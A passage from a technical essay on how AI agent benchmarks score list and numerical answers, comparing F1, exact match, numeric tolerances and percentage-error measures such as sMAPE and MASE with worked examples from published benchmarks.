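| A, B, C, D, E, E | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 or 1, depending on how it treats the extra item |

The second row shows the main problem with comparing by position. The agent missed one item at the start, so every later item moved up a place and the score fell to zero. Comparing by position makes sense only when each position has its own meaning, such as a minimum followed by a maximum.

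Order seems to be a minor problem for search agents. On GISA's 48 ordered lists, the order score was within three points of F1 for all 16 systems, so agents that found the items could usually sort them.

### The same systems under F1 and all-or-nothing scoring

Exact match and F1 can rank systems differently when the answer is a list. GISA has 50 questions whose answers are sets, averaging about 17 items. ByteDance's Seed-1.8 got 16 of the 50 sets exactly right and had a mean F1 of 56.8%. OpenAI's o4 Mini Deep Research got only 7 exactly right but had a higher mean F1, 63.0%. With 50 questions, the six-point difference in F1 could be due to chance. o4 Mini Deep Research also made many formatting errors, which may explain some of its missed exact matches.

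Much of the gap between the two scores is arithmetic. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each item right, independently, it will get every item in a list of 17 right only 17% of the time (0.9 to the power of 17). Real errors tend to cluster, so the drop is usually less steep. An all-or-nothing score still depends heavily on list length, so it isn't comparable between benchmarks with short lists and those with long ones.

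Gupta and colleagues give the most useful comparison, because they report how many answers were fully correct and how many had nothing right. The rest were partly right, either incomplete or padded with wrong items. These are the top four systems from January 2026, in percent:

| System | Fully correct | Partly right | Nothing right | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1 | 24.0 | 10.0 | 81.9 |
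| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5 | 59.4 | 20.7 | 19.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6 | 30.7 | 12.8 | 76.9 |

GPT-5 is ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on fully correct answers but behind it on F1. Fully correct answers score 1 and completely wrong ones score 0, so we can calculate the average score of the partly correct answers from the overall mean. That average is about 0.66 or 0.67 for all four systems, which means Gemini 3 Pro's partly correct answers were no better than GPT-5's. Gemini 3 Pro has the higher F1 because it had more of them and fewer complete failures. GPT-5's lead on fully correct answers is within the margin of error, but the difference in complete failures is not.

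Agents have since improved a lot on this benchmark, but the published scores don't all use the same measure. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a leaderboard run by a company that resells access to models, gives no partial credit. In August its best result was 77.0%, for Claude Opus 5 on 745 of the questions, although the model could read only search excerpts, not whole pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model reports mean F1 instead, so the two scores differ in both the measure and the tools used.

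In one of OpenRouter's sample runs, the agent had to find the universities that appeared near the top of three rankings. It named two of the five in the reference answer, Harvard and Yale, and missed Columbia, Princeton and Stanford. OpenRouter gave the answer zero, but it would have scored 0.57 under F1.

On very long answers, all-or-nothing scoring can stop distinguishing between systems. The best success rate on WideSearch in 2025 was 5.1%, for a team of agents running on OpenAI's o3. A team running on Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.6%, a difference of about three tables out of 200. On cell F1, the Claude team was ahead, with 62.2% to 57.3%. People working alone got only 4 of 20 tables completely right, so by success rate alone they look nearly useless at this work, as the agents do. That is clearly wrong about the people, who had a cell F1 of 82.4%.

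### F1 and guessing

F1 penalizes wild guesses but tolerates reasonable ones, so Gupta and colleagues are only partly right that it strictly penalizes agents that pad their lists with guesses. If an agent adds one more item that has a probability *q* of being right, its expected F1 goes from 2c/(g + w) to 2(c + q)/(g + w + 1), which is an improvement whenever q is greater than c/(g + w). That threshold is half the current F1, so agents with weaker answers can gain from less likely guesses. An agent with an F1 of 0.67 gains on average from any guess with better than a one-in-three chance of being right, while an agent with an F1 of 0.4 gains from any guess with better than a one-in-five chance.

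All-or-nothing scoring is stricter, since adding an item to a list helps only if the item is more likely than not to be correct. On DeepSearchQA, 10.3% of the leading agent's answers contained every correct item plus at least one wrong one. A list with all five correct items and one wrong one has an F1 of 0.91.

F1 does fall when an agent pads its answer heavily. In *TaxoBench* (2026), agents search for the papers that an expert would cite on a topic. The best agent in the main test had a recall of 20.9% and an F1 of 24.4%. In a later test with a differently worded prompt, newer agents reached a recall of 25.1%, mostly by listing more papers, but none had an F1 above 19.7%.

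Questions with a single answer need a separate rule. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and the agent replies "Canberra or Sydney", the F1 formula gives 0.67. Gupta and colleagues count this as a failure, which seems right, because the user still doesn't know the capital.

### When each item is useful alone

Partial credit makes sense when each item is useful without the others. A researcher who wanted 20 relevant papers and got 15 can still read the 15. A concert table with one wrong venue in 533 rows is still useful, but WideSearch's success rate counts it as a failure.

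Partial credit misleads when the items feed into one result. Suppose 24 of the 32 fees in the DABstep answer applied, with none missing. F1 would be 0.86, but a bill based on the list would still be wrong. Similarly, a scientific conclusion can include most of the right variables but be wrong because it combines them incorrectly or puts them in the wrong context. *OGDA* reports results on DiscoveryBench, where agents have to find a hypothesis that a data set supports. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, its agent scored 79.6% on F1 for naming the right variables and 17.1% on overall agreement with the reference hypothesis.

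F1 also penalizes a missing item as much as a wrong one and gives all items equal weight. Neither is appropriate for a list of drugs that a patient must avoid, where one omission could be fatal and an unnecessary entry may be only a nuisance. A benchmark for such a task should report recall separately, or at least give it more weight.

For most list tasks, it is sensible to report the share of fully correct answers alongside mean F1, as Gupta and colleagues do. This requires no extra work, since the scorer has already matched the items. When only a combined result matters, such as the total of the fees, the benchmark's creators can often avoid the problem by asking for that result and scoring it as a number.

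## How close must a number be to count as correct?

When the answer is a single number, F1 gives a near miss and a wild guess the same score, so numbers need a separate rule. Most benchmarks set a tolerance, the largest error that still counts as correct. The right tolerance depends on why two careful people might give different numbers.

### Why careful people get different numbers

Some questions, such as the number of payments in a file or the total of an invoice, have one right value, and even a tiny error means that something went wrong. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) asks agents 70 questions about 1,435 scanned US Treasury publications. One asks for the combined balance of the states' unemployment trust fund accounts in June 1945. The answer is $6,679,298,407.45, but the 8 in it is so faint in the scan that it looks like a 6. Ten agents tried the question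 three times each. Eleven of the 30 attempts were right, and 16 gave the same figure with a 6 in place of the 8.

That misreading is off by $2,000, or 0.00003%. With a tolerance of 1%, every wrong number the agents gave would have counted as correct, so Tambi and colleagues allow an error of only about a dollar.

Correct answers can also differ because of rounding. The scoring rules of *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, reject 0.12 when the reference is 0.125, unless the question sets its own tolerance. That is harsh if the question asks for two decimal places, because Python rounds 0.125 to 0.12, while most people learned at school to round it to 0.13. A tolerance of half a unit in the last requested place, measured from the unrounded value, accepts both answers.

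In *VADE* (2026), a set of tasks built from professional sources, Grok 4.6 failed a task by answering 86.64% for 22,563/26,044, which is 86.634%. A model also failed for writing 108% where the task required 108.0%. Borderline cases like these, including some about page references and formatting, make up 2.8% of the failed answers. Strict scoring therefore lowers agents' scores a little, but it doesn't explain most failures.

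Data can also change after publication. The Treasury bulletins behind *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) often revise a figure months or years later, so two agents can copy different numbers from two genuine documents. Widening the tolerance is a poor solution because a revision can be larger than a real mistake. It is better to specify which version of the data to use. Tambi and colleagues tell agents to use the latest revision, and *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), a test on data from the EU's statistics office, compares answers with a fixed reference.

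Some numbers depend on the method used to compute them. A question in *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biology data, asks how many cells remain after filtering. The reference answer is 1,374,915, but sound analyses can give slightly different counts, for example because they apply the filters in a different order. The scorer therefore accepts any answer within 50 cells of the reference.

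### Absolute tolerance, relative tolerance and floors

Under an absolute tolerance *t*, the agent's number *a* counts as correct if |a − r| ≤ t, where *r* is the reference number and *t* is in the same units as the answer, such as dollars or cells. Under a relative tolerance *p*, it counts as correct if |a − r| ≤ p|r|, so the permitted error grows with the size of the reference. Relative tolerance suits estimates of quantities that vary widely in size, such as populations or revenues.

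Benchmarks that ask questions about charts usually set *p* at 5%. Applied to other quantities, the same 5% gives some odd results:

| Quantity | Reference | What 5% permits | A more sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 2008 | Any year from 1908 to 2108 | Exact match |
| Treasury balance | $6.68 billion | $334 million either way | $1 either way |
| Cells left after filtering | 1,374,915 | 68,745 cells either way | 50 cells either way |
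| Change in temperature | 0.02 °C | 0.001 °C either way | A fixed amount, such as 0.05 °C |

*EvoChart* (2024) noted that earlier chart benchmarks, which allow a 5% error, would accept 1995 for 2008. Its own scorer requires an exact match for any value printed on the chart and allows the 5% error only for values that a reader has to estimate. *ChartQAPro* allows a 5% error for most numbers but requires an exact match for years. *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (2023) allows one year either way, because historians often have only an estimated date for an event.

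A relative tolerance can be both too loose and too strict for longitude, which is measured from an arbitrary line through Greenwich. A 5% tolerance allows an error of about 180 km for Lilongwe, Malawi, at about 33.77 degrees east, but only about 1 km for Accra, Ghana, at about 0.19 degrees west. It would accept a point far outside Lilongwe and reject much of Accra.

A percentage tolerance allows no error when the reference answer is zero. The scoring code of *NuclearQAv2* (2026), a test of nuclear science, divides the error by the reference and accepts results of up to 15%. If the reference is 0, the division fails and the code skips the answer, so even a correct 0 gets no credit.

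A floor sets a minimum for either the scorer's divisor or the width of the tolerance band. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) divides by at least 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. But when the correct answer is zero, only answers within half a billionth of it pass, so 0.001 still fails. A useful floor has to be about as large as an acceptable error.

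### TerraBench's combined rule

*TerraBench* combines all three ideas in one formula. Its 403 tasks, selected from 792 candidates, cover eight areas, including weather, agriculture and hurricanes. In some tasks the agent combines satellite images with weather records and maps. In others it runs crop or traffic simulators, or reconstructs a figure from a published paper. The agent has 77 tools and must return its answer as named fields, each with its own tolerances.

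For a numerical field with absolute tolerance *t*, relative tolerance *p* and floor *f*, the scorer computes

λ = max(t, p|r|, f) and n = |a − r|/λ.

Here λ is the effective tolerance, and *n* is the error measured in tolerance-widths. The pass/fail score, Hit@tol, is 1 if n ≤ 1 and 0 otherwise. The graded score, NumScore, is also 1 if n ≤ 1, but for larger n it is 2^−(n − 1), so it halves with each additional tolerance-width of error.

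Suppose a field is for a district's monthly rainfall. The reference is 40 mm, with an absolute tolerance of 1 mm, a relative tolerance of 5% and a floor of 0.5 mm. Five percent of 40 mm is 2 mm, the largest of the three, so λ is 2 mm. An answer of 41.5 mm scores 1 on both Hit@tol and NumScore. An answer of 43 mm is off by 3 mm, or 1.5λ, so it fails Hit@tol but gets a NumScore of 2^−0.5, or 0.71. Answers of 44, 46 and 48 mm get NumScores of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

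In a dry month with a reference of 0.4 mm, 5% would allow an error of only 0.02 mm. The absolute tolerance applies instead, so an answer of 1 mm passes. The floor does not affect the result in either month. Since *t* and *f* are both fixed amounts, only the larger one can affect a result.

The scorer averages the fields within each task and then averages the tasks, so a Hit@tol of 22.9 does not mean that an agent solved 22.9% of the tasks. Fields that contain text need an exact match and count the same in both scores. These are the results for six of the models:

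| Model | Tool use | Graded answers | Answers within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2 | 28.4 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.0 | 26.5 | 21.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 21.2 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 40.0 | 7.5 | 5.9 |

Stronger models have come out since, so the scores are already dated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly leads GPT-5.5 in tool use, but its lead in answers within tolerance could be chance, because the 95% intervals (19.2 to 26.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17.3 to 24.5 for GPT-5.5) overlap for most of their width.

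The tool-use score compares the agent's tool calls with those in a reference trace. Choosing the right tools counts for 30% of the score and giving them the right arguments for 20%. Using the right families of tools, calling them in the right order and making valid calls count for 15% each. The last 5% is for calls that run successfully.

*TerraBench* interprets the gap between 59.2 and 22.9 as evidence that agents find it easier to organise the tools than to get the numbers right. That is plausible, but the size of the gap doesn't mean much. The published components imply that about 16 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 59 points came from making calls that were valid and ran, whether or not they were the right calls, while Hit@tol gives no comparable easy credit.

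Tool use correlates modestly with the graded answer score: 0.36 for choosing the right tools, 0.36 for their order, 0.33 for using the right families of tools and 0.19 for arguments. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in answer scores. The tool measures predict better when combined in a regression. Given one run with every field within tolerance and one that falls short, the regression ranks the successful run higher about 80% of the time. The regression pools runs from different models, so some of that accuracy probably comes from separating strong models from weak ones.

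The low figure for arguments is surprising, because wrong arguments are among the most common failures on the benchmark. The figure is probably low because the argument score covers only calls that match a step in the reference trace, so an agent can skip most of the steps and still score well. GPT-5.4 has the highest argument score of any model, 54.1, but only 9.8 for answers within tolerance.

### Who sets the tolerance, and on what evidence

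Papers often copy their tolerance from earlier work. *ChartAgent* (2025), a paper on an agent that reads charts, justifies its 5% tolerance by citing nine earlier works that used it. Mukherjee and Ren (2025), in *EncQA*, use the same tolerance even where an exact answer exists. When a chart shows 36 shapes in five categories, the average per category is exactly 7.2, but their rule also accepts 7 and 7.5. They acknowledge that the measure gives little idea of how far off an answer is, so they add a symmetric percentage error to measure this.

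TerraBench's annotators checked the tolerances by hand for any that were unrealistically strict or too permissive. Two annotators independently judged 50 candidate tasks and agreed on 88% of them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.69). But they were deciding whether to accept each task as a whole, and the tolerance was only one of eight criteria, so their agreement is weak evidence that two experts would choose the same tolerance. An independent expert audit is planned but has not yet been done.

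A good tolerance accepts the answers that sound methods produce and excludes those that known mistakes produce. The 50-cell tolerance in *SpatialBench* reflects how much reasonable implementations differ, which sets a lower limit. To check that a tolerance isn't too wide, Tambi and colleagues list plausible wrong answers for each question, such as a misread digit, the neighbouring year's figure or a flipped sign, and use a program to confirm that the accepted range excludes them all. If no tolerance can meet both requirements, the question needs rewriting.

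The tolerance can change how two systems compare. *ChartAgent* reports accuracy for 11 systems at six tolerances. At a 1% tolerance, its agent scores 59.8% and GPT-4o scores 42.1%. At 0.1%, the scores are 40.2% and 39.2%, so the agent has almost no advantage when answers must be nearly exact.

Widening a tolerance can only turn wrong answers into right ones, so no system's accuracy should fall. But DePlot, one of the 11 systems, drops from 41.4% at a tolerance of 5% to 40.3% at 10%, so something besides the tolerance must have changed between the two columns.

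The same problem is more serious in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026), where a small language model judged answers about Indian financial regulation. Pall ran the judge with three different instructions, which allowed no rounding, a 0.1% difference or a 1% difference, and found that seven of the twelve models moved four or more places in the ranking. But eleven of the twelve scored lower with the 1% allowance than with none. The judge evidently wasn't applying the tolerance as a rule, and the new wording must have changed its other verdicts too. The result supports leaving numerical comparisons to ordinary code more than it shows how tolerance affects rankings.

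### Units and percentages

A scorer with the right tolerance can still compare the wrong numbers. If the reference is 0.12 and the agent writes 12%, the two are equal, but GAIA's scoring code deletes percent signs and so compares 12 with 0.12. A scorer that accepted both forms everywhere would make a different mistake. If the correct answer were a rise of 0.12%, it would also accept 12%, which is a hundred times too large.

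An absolute tolerance can also become too loose when the reference answer uses a different scale. An allowance of 0.5 may be reasonable for a share of 12 percent, but if the reference file lists the same share as 0.12, that allowance accepts anything from −0.38 to 0.62.

*ChartAgent* has GPT-4o rewrite the reference and the response in a common form before comparing them, for instance by turning 2.5 km into 2,500 m. In one of its examples "4K" becomes 4,000, while in another "5K" becomes 5 to match a reference of 5. Both can be right, since a chart's axis may already be in thousands, but the scorer has to use the one that fits the chart. A manual review of 100 examples from each data set found that more than 97% of the rewrites were accurate.

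In engineering, a wrong unit can be worse than a wrong number. *WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on wireless networks and gives zero for a unit mismatch, however close the numbers are. An answer of 30 dBm (a power of one watt) scores zero if the reference is 30 dB (a ratio of 1,000).

The scorer also gives zero when the answer and the reference have different powers of ten. As written, this rule would give zero to an answer of 999 (9.99 × 10²) when the reference is 1,000 (1.00 × 10³), although the error is only 0.1%. The rule is also unnecessary, since the scorer already gives zero for a numerical error above 10%.

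*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* uses a simpler method for units: it checks the value and the unit separately and requires both to be correct, so a reader can see which one was wrong.

### Questions with two defensible values

In seven of the 70 TreasuryQA tasks, the printed figure disagrees with the totals in its own table. Tambi and colleagues use the value that the totals imply. That value is probably correct, but an agent that copies the published figure could lose the point for an answer that an accountant might well defend. Before the main run, the researchers also reworded eight questions that could be read in more than one way, and they reworded another after a pilot.

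*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) dealt with conflicting sources in a set of short factual questions by dropping 44 numerical questions whose sources differed from the reference by more than 5% and adding an accepted range to the reference answers of others. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the reference is 33.7738 and the accepted range is 33.7586 to 33.8022. A plus-or-minus rule could not produce this range because it extends almost twice as far to the east as to the west. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

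A range works when the values between its ends are also reasonable, which is often not the case when a question has two separate readings. If an invoice comes to $100 before tax and $120 after, a range from $100 to $120 also accepts $110, which is wrong either way. Using two separate reference answers would avoid this, but rewording the question to mention tax is better.

### Pass/fail or graded credit

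One argument for graded credit is that a tolerance cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. In the rainfall example, 42 mm passes and 42.1 mm fails, although a farmer wouldn't notice the difference. NumScore gives 42.1 mm a score of 0.97.

Graded credit can also show how an agent fails. Tong and colleagues give full credit for errors up to 1%, 0.9 up to 5% and 0.7 up to 10%. On this scale, GPT-4o without tools scores 68.0 and a pipeline with tools scores 84.6. Under near-exact scoring, they fall to 51.8 and 79.1, so the gap grows from 17 points to 27. Much of the credit GPT-4o loses under near-exact scoring is for answers that were roughly right, which matters to an engineer who needs only a rough figure.

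A close number doesn't always come from a nearly correct method. On the Treasury question, the misread digit would earn full credit under these tiers. An agent that left out the fund's earnings would be 7% off, and one that took the total from the wrong row would be 9.5% off, yet both would get 0.7. None of these answers would be acceptable in a set of accounts. TerraBench's formula with a tolerance of $1 would give all three almost no credit, so graded credit does little harm if the tolerance is narrow enough.

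A pass rate is easier to interpret than a graded mean such as KramaBench's, which mixes full and partial credit. The pass rate is the share of answers that someone could use.

Partial credit made little difference on *TerraBench*. The six commercial models rank in the same order with or without it, and it adds only 5.6 points to Claude Sonnet 4.6's result. That averages about 0.07 credit per missed field, so most of the model's failures were far off or had no usable answer. Partial credit would matter more on a benchmark where answers often fall just outside the tolerance. It is worth reporting alongside the pass rate for estimates, but for counts, identifiers and sums of money it mostly rewards mistakes that happen to be small.

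## What does symmetric percentage error measure, and when does it mislead?

Percentage errors, unlike tolerances, don't require someone to choose a cutoff for each question. They measure each miss relative to the size of the numbers involved, so a scorer can average misses in dollars, days and kilometres. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the reference, while the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides it by the combined size of the answer and the reference. Both come from forecasting, and some benchmarks use sMAPE to score answers that are estimates.

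### Two formulas with the same name

Write *aᵢ* for the agent's number on question *i*, *rᵢ* for the reference and *n* for the number of questions. One version of sMAPE is

sMAPE = (100%/n) × Σ |aᵢ − rᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + |rᵢ|),

which runs from 0 to 100%. The other version divides by the average of the two sizes instead of their sum:

sMAPE = (100%/n) × Σ |aᵢ − rᵢ| / ((|aᵢ| + |rᵢ|)/2).

Symmetric percentage error runs from 0 to 200% when the absolute difference between the predicted and correct values is divided by the average of their magnitudes. Each score is exactly double what it would be if the difference were divided by the sum of their magnitudes. Some papers don't multiply by 100%. Mukherjee and Ren omit this step for their chart questions, so those scores range from 0 to 2.

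Papers often don't make clear which version they use. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thoth*, trained language models to work with time series and reported a forecasting SMAPE of 0.432 for their larger model. This is an error of 21.6% on the 0 to 100% scale, not 43%, because they use the version that runs to 2. The formula is in an appendix, and the only hint in the main results is another model's score of 1.166, which would be impossible on a scale that ended at 1. Lin and colleagues also multiply the error by 1.1 when a model returns the wrong number of values, so their scores can reach 2.2.

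A printed formula doesn't always show whether the scale ends at 100% or 200%. In *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction*, Benziane, Lardeux and colleagues (2025) give the 0 to 200% formula for their sales forecasts, then replace its denominator with one that can't get close to zero. As printed, the new denominator omits the division by two, so the 37.03% they report for their proposed method on grocery sales could be out of 100 or out of 200.

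The *SMAPE* documentation for the software library PerMetrics lists one function with a maximum of 200% and another with a maximum of 2. Scoring an answer of 150 against a reference of 100 shows which version is in use. The result should be 20% on the 0 to 100% scale, 40% on the 0 to 200% scale or 0.4 on the 0 to 2 scale. Values below use the 0 to 100% scale unless otherwise stated.

### Equal misses, unequal errors

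When both numbers are positive, only their ratio matters. Let k = a/r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by r gives

error = |k − 1| / (k + 1).

An answer of 150 against 100 therefore has the same error as 150 million against 100 million. For small misses the error is about half the ordinary percentage, so an answer that is 5% too high scores 2.4%. Larger misses behave less intuitively:

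| Reference | Answer | Ordinary percentage error | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 50% | 20% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 200 | 100% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 900% | 81.8% |
| 0 | 0.001 | Undefined | 100% |
| 0 | 1,000 | Undefined | 100% |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 200% | 100% |
| 2009 | 2018 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

If the reference is 100, symmetric percentage error gives a larger error to an answer of 50 than to an answer of 150, though both are off by 50. An answer that is double the reference gets the same error as one that is half of it. This makes sense for order-of-magnitude estimates, where those feel like equal mistakes, but less sense for a budget, where being $50 over and $50 under may matter equally.

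The zero rows show a more serious problem. If the reference is zero, the miss and the combined size are the same number, so any wrong answer gets a 100% error. An agent that reports 0.001 mm of rain on a dry day does as badly as one that reports a metre. If the agent also answers zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and the scorer needs a special rule to accept the correct answer.

An estimate with the wrong sign also gets an error of 100%, however small the miss is, because the distance between a positive and a negative number equals the sum of their absolute values. This rules out sMAPE for many quantities that agents have to estimate, such as profits, temperature changes and regression coefficients. If an agent estimates a trend of −0.1 and the reference is 0.1, the difference may be well within the noise in the data, but the agent still gets the worst possible score.

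A floor on the denominator helps only if it suits the data. Benziane and colleagues use a floor of 0.6, but their sales figures and final forecasts are whole numbers, so the floor takes effect only when both are zero. A forecast of one sale on a day with none still has an error of 91%.

Calendar years cause the same problem as under a relative tolerance. An answer of 2018 looks nearly perfect when the reference is 2009. Some temperature scales, like calendar years, have an arbitrary zero. If the temperature is 10 °C and an agent answers 20 °C, the error is 33.3%. The same two temperatures give an error of 15.3% in Fahrenheit and 1.7% in kelvins.

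### Forty years of argument about symmetry

The word "symmetric" has caused confusion since the 1980s, a history the statistician Rob Hyndman traces in *Errors on percentage errors*, a blog post that R-bloggers republished. In 1985 J. Scott Armstrong noted that MAPE favours low estimates, because an estimate of a positive quantity can't be more than 100% too low but can be 3,000% too high. He proposed dividing the error by the average of the forecast and the actual value, and gave the measure's range as 0 to 200.

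That range was wrong because Armstrong's formula added the two numbers without taking their absolute values. If one is negative, the total can be negative or zero, so the error can be negative or infinite even though it is called absolute. In 1986, Flores published a version that gives half the value and wrongly stated its upper limit as 100.

Armstrong seems to have lost interest in the idea. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) compared error measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly economic series in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, but Hyndman points out that they left out Armstrong's own proposal. For tuning a model on a set of series, they recommended a measure that compares each error with that of a random-walk forecast, which repeats the last known value.

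Spyros Makridakis revived the symmetric version in 1993 with an example. If the actual value is 150 and the forecast is 100, the ordinary percentage error is 33%. If the actual value is 100 and the forecast is 150, it is 50%, although the forecast is off by 50 in both cases. Dividing instead by the combined size of the actual and forecast values makes both errors 20% on the scale used here.

Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error*, objected that sMAPE is far from symmetric. Hyndman illustrates their point with an actual value of 100 and forecasts of 110 and 90. MAPE is 10% for both forecasts, but sMAPE is 4.8% for the high one and 5.3% for the low one.

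Both sides' arithmetic was correct. Makridakis swapped the forecast and the actual value, while Goodwin and Lawton kept the actual value fixed and moved the forecast up and down. A benchmark also keeps the reference fixed while agents' answers vary, so sMAPE is asymmetric in the sense that matters more for comparing agents, unless the benchmark's designers think of errors as ratios.

The measure became widely known through the M3 forecasting competition in 2000. Hyndman could not reproduce the competition's published results with any of the measure's definitions. The version most AI papers now use, which takes the absolute value of each number separately, came from an unpublished 2004 working paper by Chen and Yang.

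Hyndman considers the debate about symmetry not very useful, because the right scale depends on the problem. The debate is also confusing, and Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, stated the direction of MAPE's bias backwards, as Hyndman later admitted. Their more important objection was that percentage errors often produce infinite, undefined or negative values on ordinary data. They showed this with a series from the M3 competition, monthly returns on Disney stock and monthly sales of a lubricant.

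### Scaling by a baseline

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead. It divides the forecast errors by the average error of a naive method, which predicts that each value will equal the one before it. They calculate the naive error on data the forecaster has already seen. If sales change by an average of 10 units from month to month and a forecast is off by 20, the scaled error is 2. MASE works with zeros and negative values, and it was the only measure they compared that gave usable results on all three example series.

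*A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (2015) supports their recommendation on statistical grounds. It shows that MASE works with a standard test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, while various other measures do not. However, MASE still divides by the naive error. If the past data hardly change, that error is tiny and a modest miss produces a huge score. If they don't change at all, the score is undefined.

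Most benchmark questions have no previous value to use as a naive forecast. A natural substitute is the average of the reference answers to similar questions. Writing r̄ for that average,

MASE = mean of |aᵢ − rᵢ| / mean of |rᵢ − r̄|.

The denominator is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the references from their mean. A score of 1 means that an agent did no better than if it had answered every question with that mean.

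This comparison is useful because a low sMAPE may only mean that the answers were easy to guess. Mukherjee and Ren found that, on charts that show values as areas or shades of colour, models' sMAPE was about the same or lower when they estimated a chart's average than when they read a single value. This surprised them, since computing an average seems to involve reading the values.

This may be because the chart values come from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. A model that always answered 50 would have an sMAPE of about 4% on single values. Averages of five such values vary less, so the same answer would score about 1.8% on them. Dividing each error by the natural spread of the answers would remove this advantage.

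The choice of metric can change rankings in forecasting too. On Benziane and colleagues' grocery data, one of eleven methods ranked second on SMAPE and seventh on MASE, although the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

### The logarithm of the ratio

Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, measures relative error with log(prediction/actual) instead of a percentage. This measure is symmetric for ratios, so with natural logarithms an answer that is twice the reference scores 0.69 and one that is half the reference scores −0.69. A scorer can then average the absolute values or the squares. The log ratio doesn't work when either number is zero or negative.

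For a single positive answer, sMAPE and the log ratio contain the same information, since

|a − r| / (a + r) = tanh(½ |ln(a/r)|).

The function tanh maps any positive number into the range from 0 to 1, so sMAPE is a log ratio with an upper limit. sMAPE and the log ratio always rank two answers to the same question in the same order of closeness, but they can rank agents differently overall.

Suppose one agent answers nine questions exactly and gets the tenth wrong by a factor of a million, perhaps through a unit error. A second agent is off by a factor of two on all ten. The first agent has an sMAPE of 10% and a mean absolute log ratio of 1.38. The second has an sMAPE of 33.3% and a mean absolute log ratio of 0.69. The first agent therefore ranks higher by sMAPE, and the second ranks higher by log ratio.

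Neither verdict is clearly wrong. The ceiling keeps one absurd answer from ruining an otherwise good score, which helps on a benchmark with only a few dozen estimates. But an answer that is off by a factor of 100 already has an error of 98%, so a far worse answer would score almost the same. If the estimates are drug doses or loads on a bridge, the log ratio reflects the danger better.

### The best guess depends on the measure

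An agent often can't determine a number exactly and has to choose among several plausible values. The choice that minimises its expected error depends on how the benchmark measures error.

Suppose the agent's evidence leaves 50, 100 and 300 equally likely. These are its best answers:

| Measure | Best answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 150 | It is the mean |
| Squared log ratio | 114 | It is the geometric mean |
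| Absolute error, or MASE with a fixed scale | 100 | It is the median |
| sMAPE | 100 | It happens to match the median here |
| MAPE | 50 | Misses count for more when the true value is small |

Under MAPE, answering 100 gives errors of 100%, 0 and 67% in the three cases, an average of 56%. Answering 50 gives 0, 50% and 83%, an average of 44%. An agent would therefore score better by giving the lowest plausible value, even though the truth is twice as likely to be higher.

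*Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) examines the same problem in model fitting. It shows that a best model exists under MAPE and adapts quantile regression to find it. In effect, the fit weights each data point by one divided by its value, so small values pull the predictions down.

Tofallis found that the bias also affects the choice between finished models, because picking the one with the lowest MAPE systematically favors models that predict too low. For example, an agent that always answers half the true value has a MAPE of 50%, while one that always answers double has a MAPE of 100%. In Tofallis's simulations, where the scatter in the data grew with the size of the values, the log ratio was far better than MAPE at selecting the right model.

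sMAPE doesn't reward low guesses in this way, but its ceiling has a side effect. If 10, 11, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are equally likely, the median is 100, but the answer with the lowest expected sMAPE is 11. It is very close in two cases out of five, and being wrong by a factor of 100 costs little more than being wrong by a factor of 10. A benchmark that asks for estimates should therefore tell agents how it will score them. Otherwise it partly tests whether they guess the measure.

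### Exact match and sMAPE on the same answers

Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025) published the most detailed comparison of these measures on language models, *Time to Revisit Exact Match*. They collected 3,434 questions whose answers are dates, ages or lengths of time. Of these, 1,697 came from Test of Time, a synthetic benchmark, and 1,737 from TempTabQA, which asks about Wikipedia tables. They tested six open models, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

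Abbood and colleagues use the 0 to 100% version of sMAPE. An answer the scorer can't parse counts as a 100% error, and a correct zero counts as no error. They exclude dates, for the reason the 2018 example shows, so the metric covers 2,742 questions, while exact match covers all of them.

The models are now old, and they worked without tools. An agent today could do most of this date arithmetic with a line of code, so the results are a poor guide to current ability. They are still good evidence of how the measures behave.

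The first three measures in this table are simple averages of each model's eight published results (four subsets, each with two kinds of prompt). The last column comes from the published counts of answers that could be scored.

| Model | Exact match | sMAPE | MASE | Unparseable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.8% | 11.5% | 1.3 | 9.9% |
| Phi-4 | 69.7% | 12.4% | 3.0 | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.5% | 8.4% | 2.9 | 1.9% |
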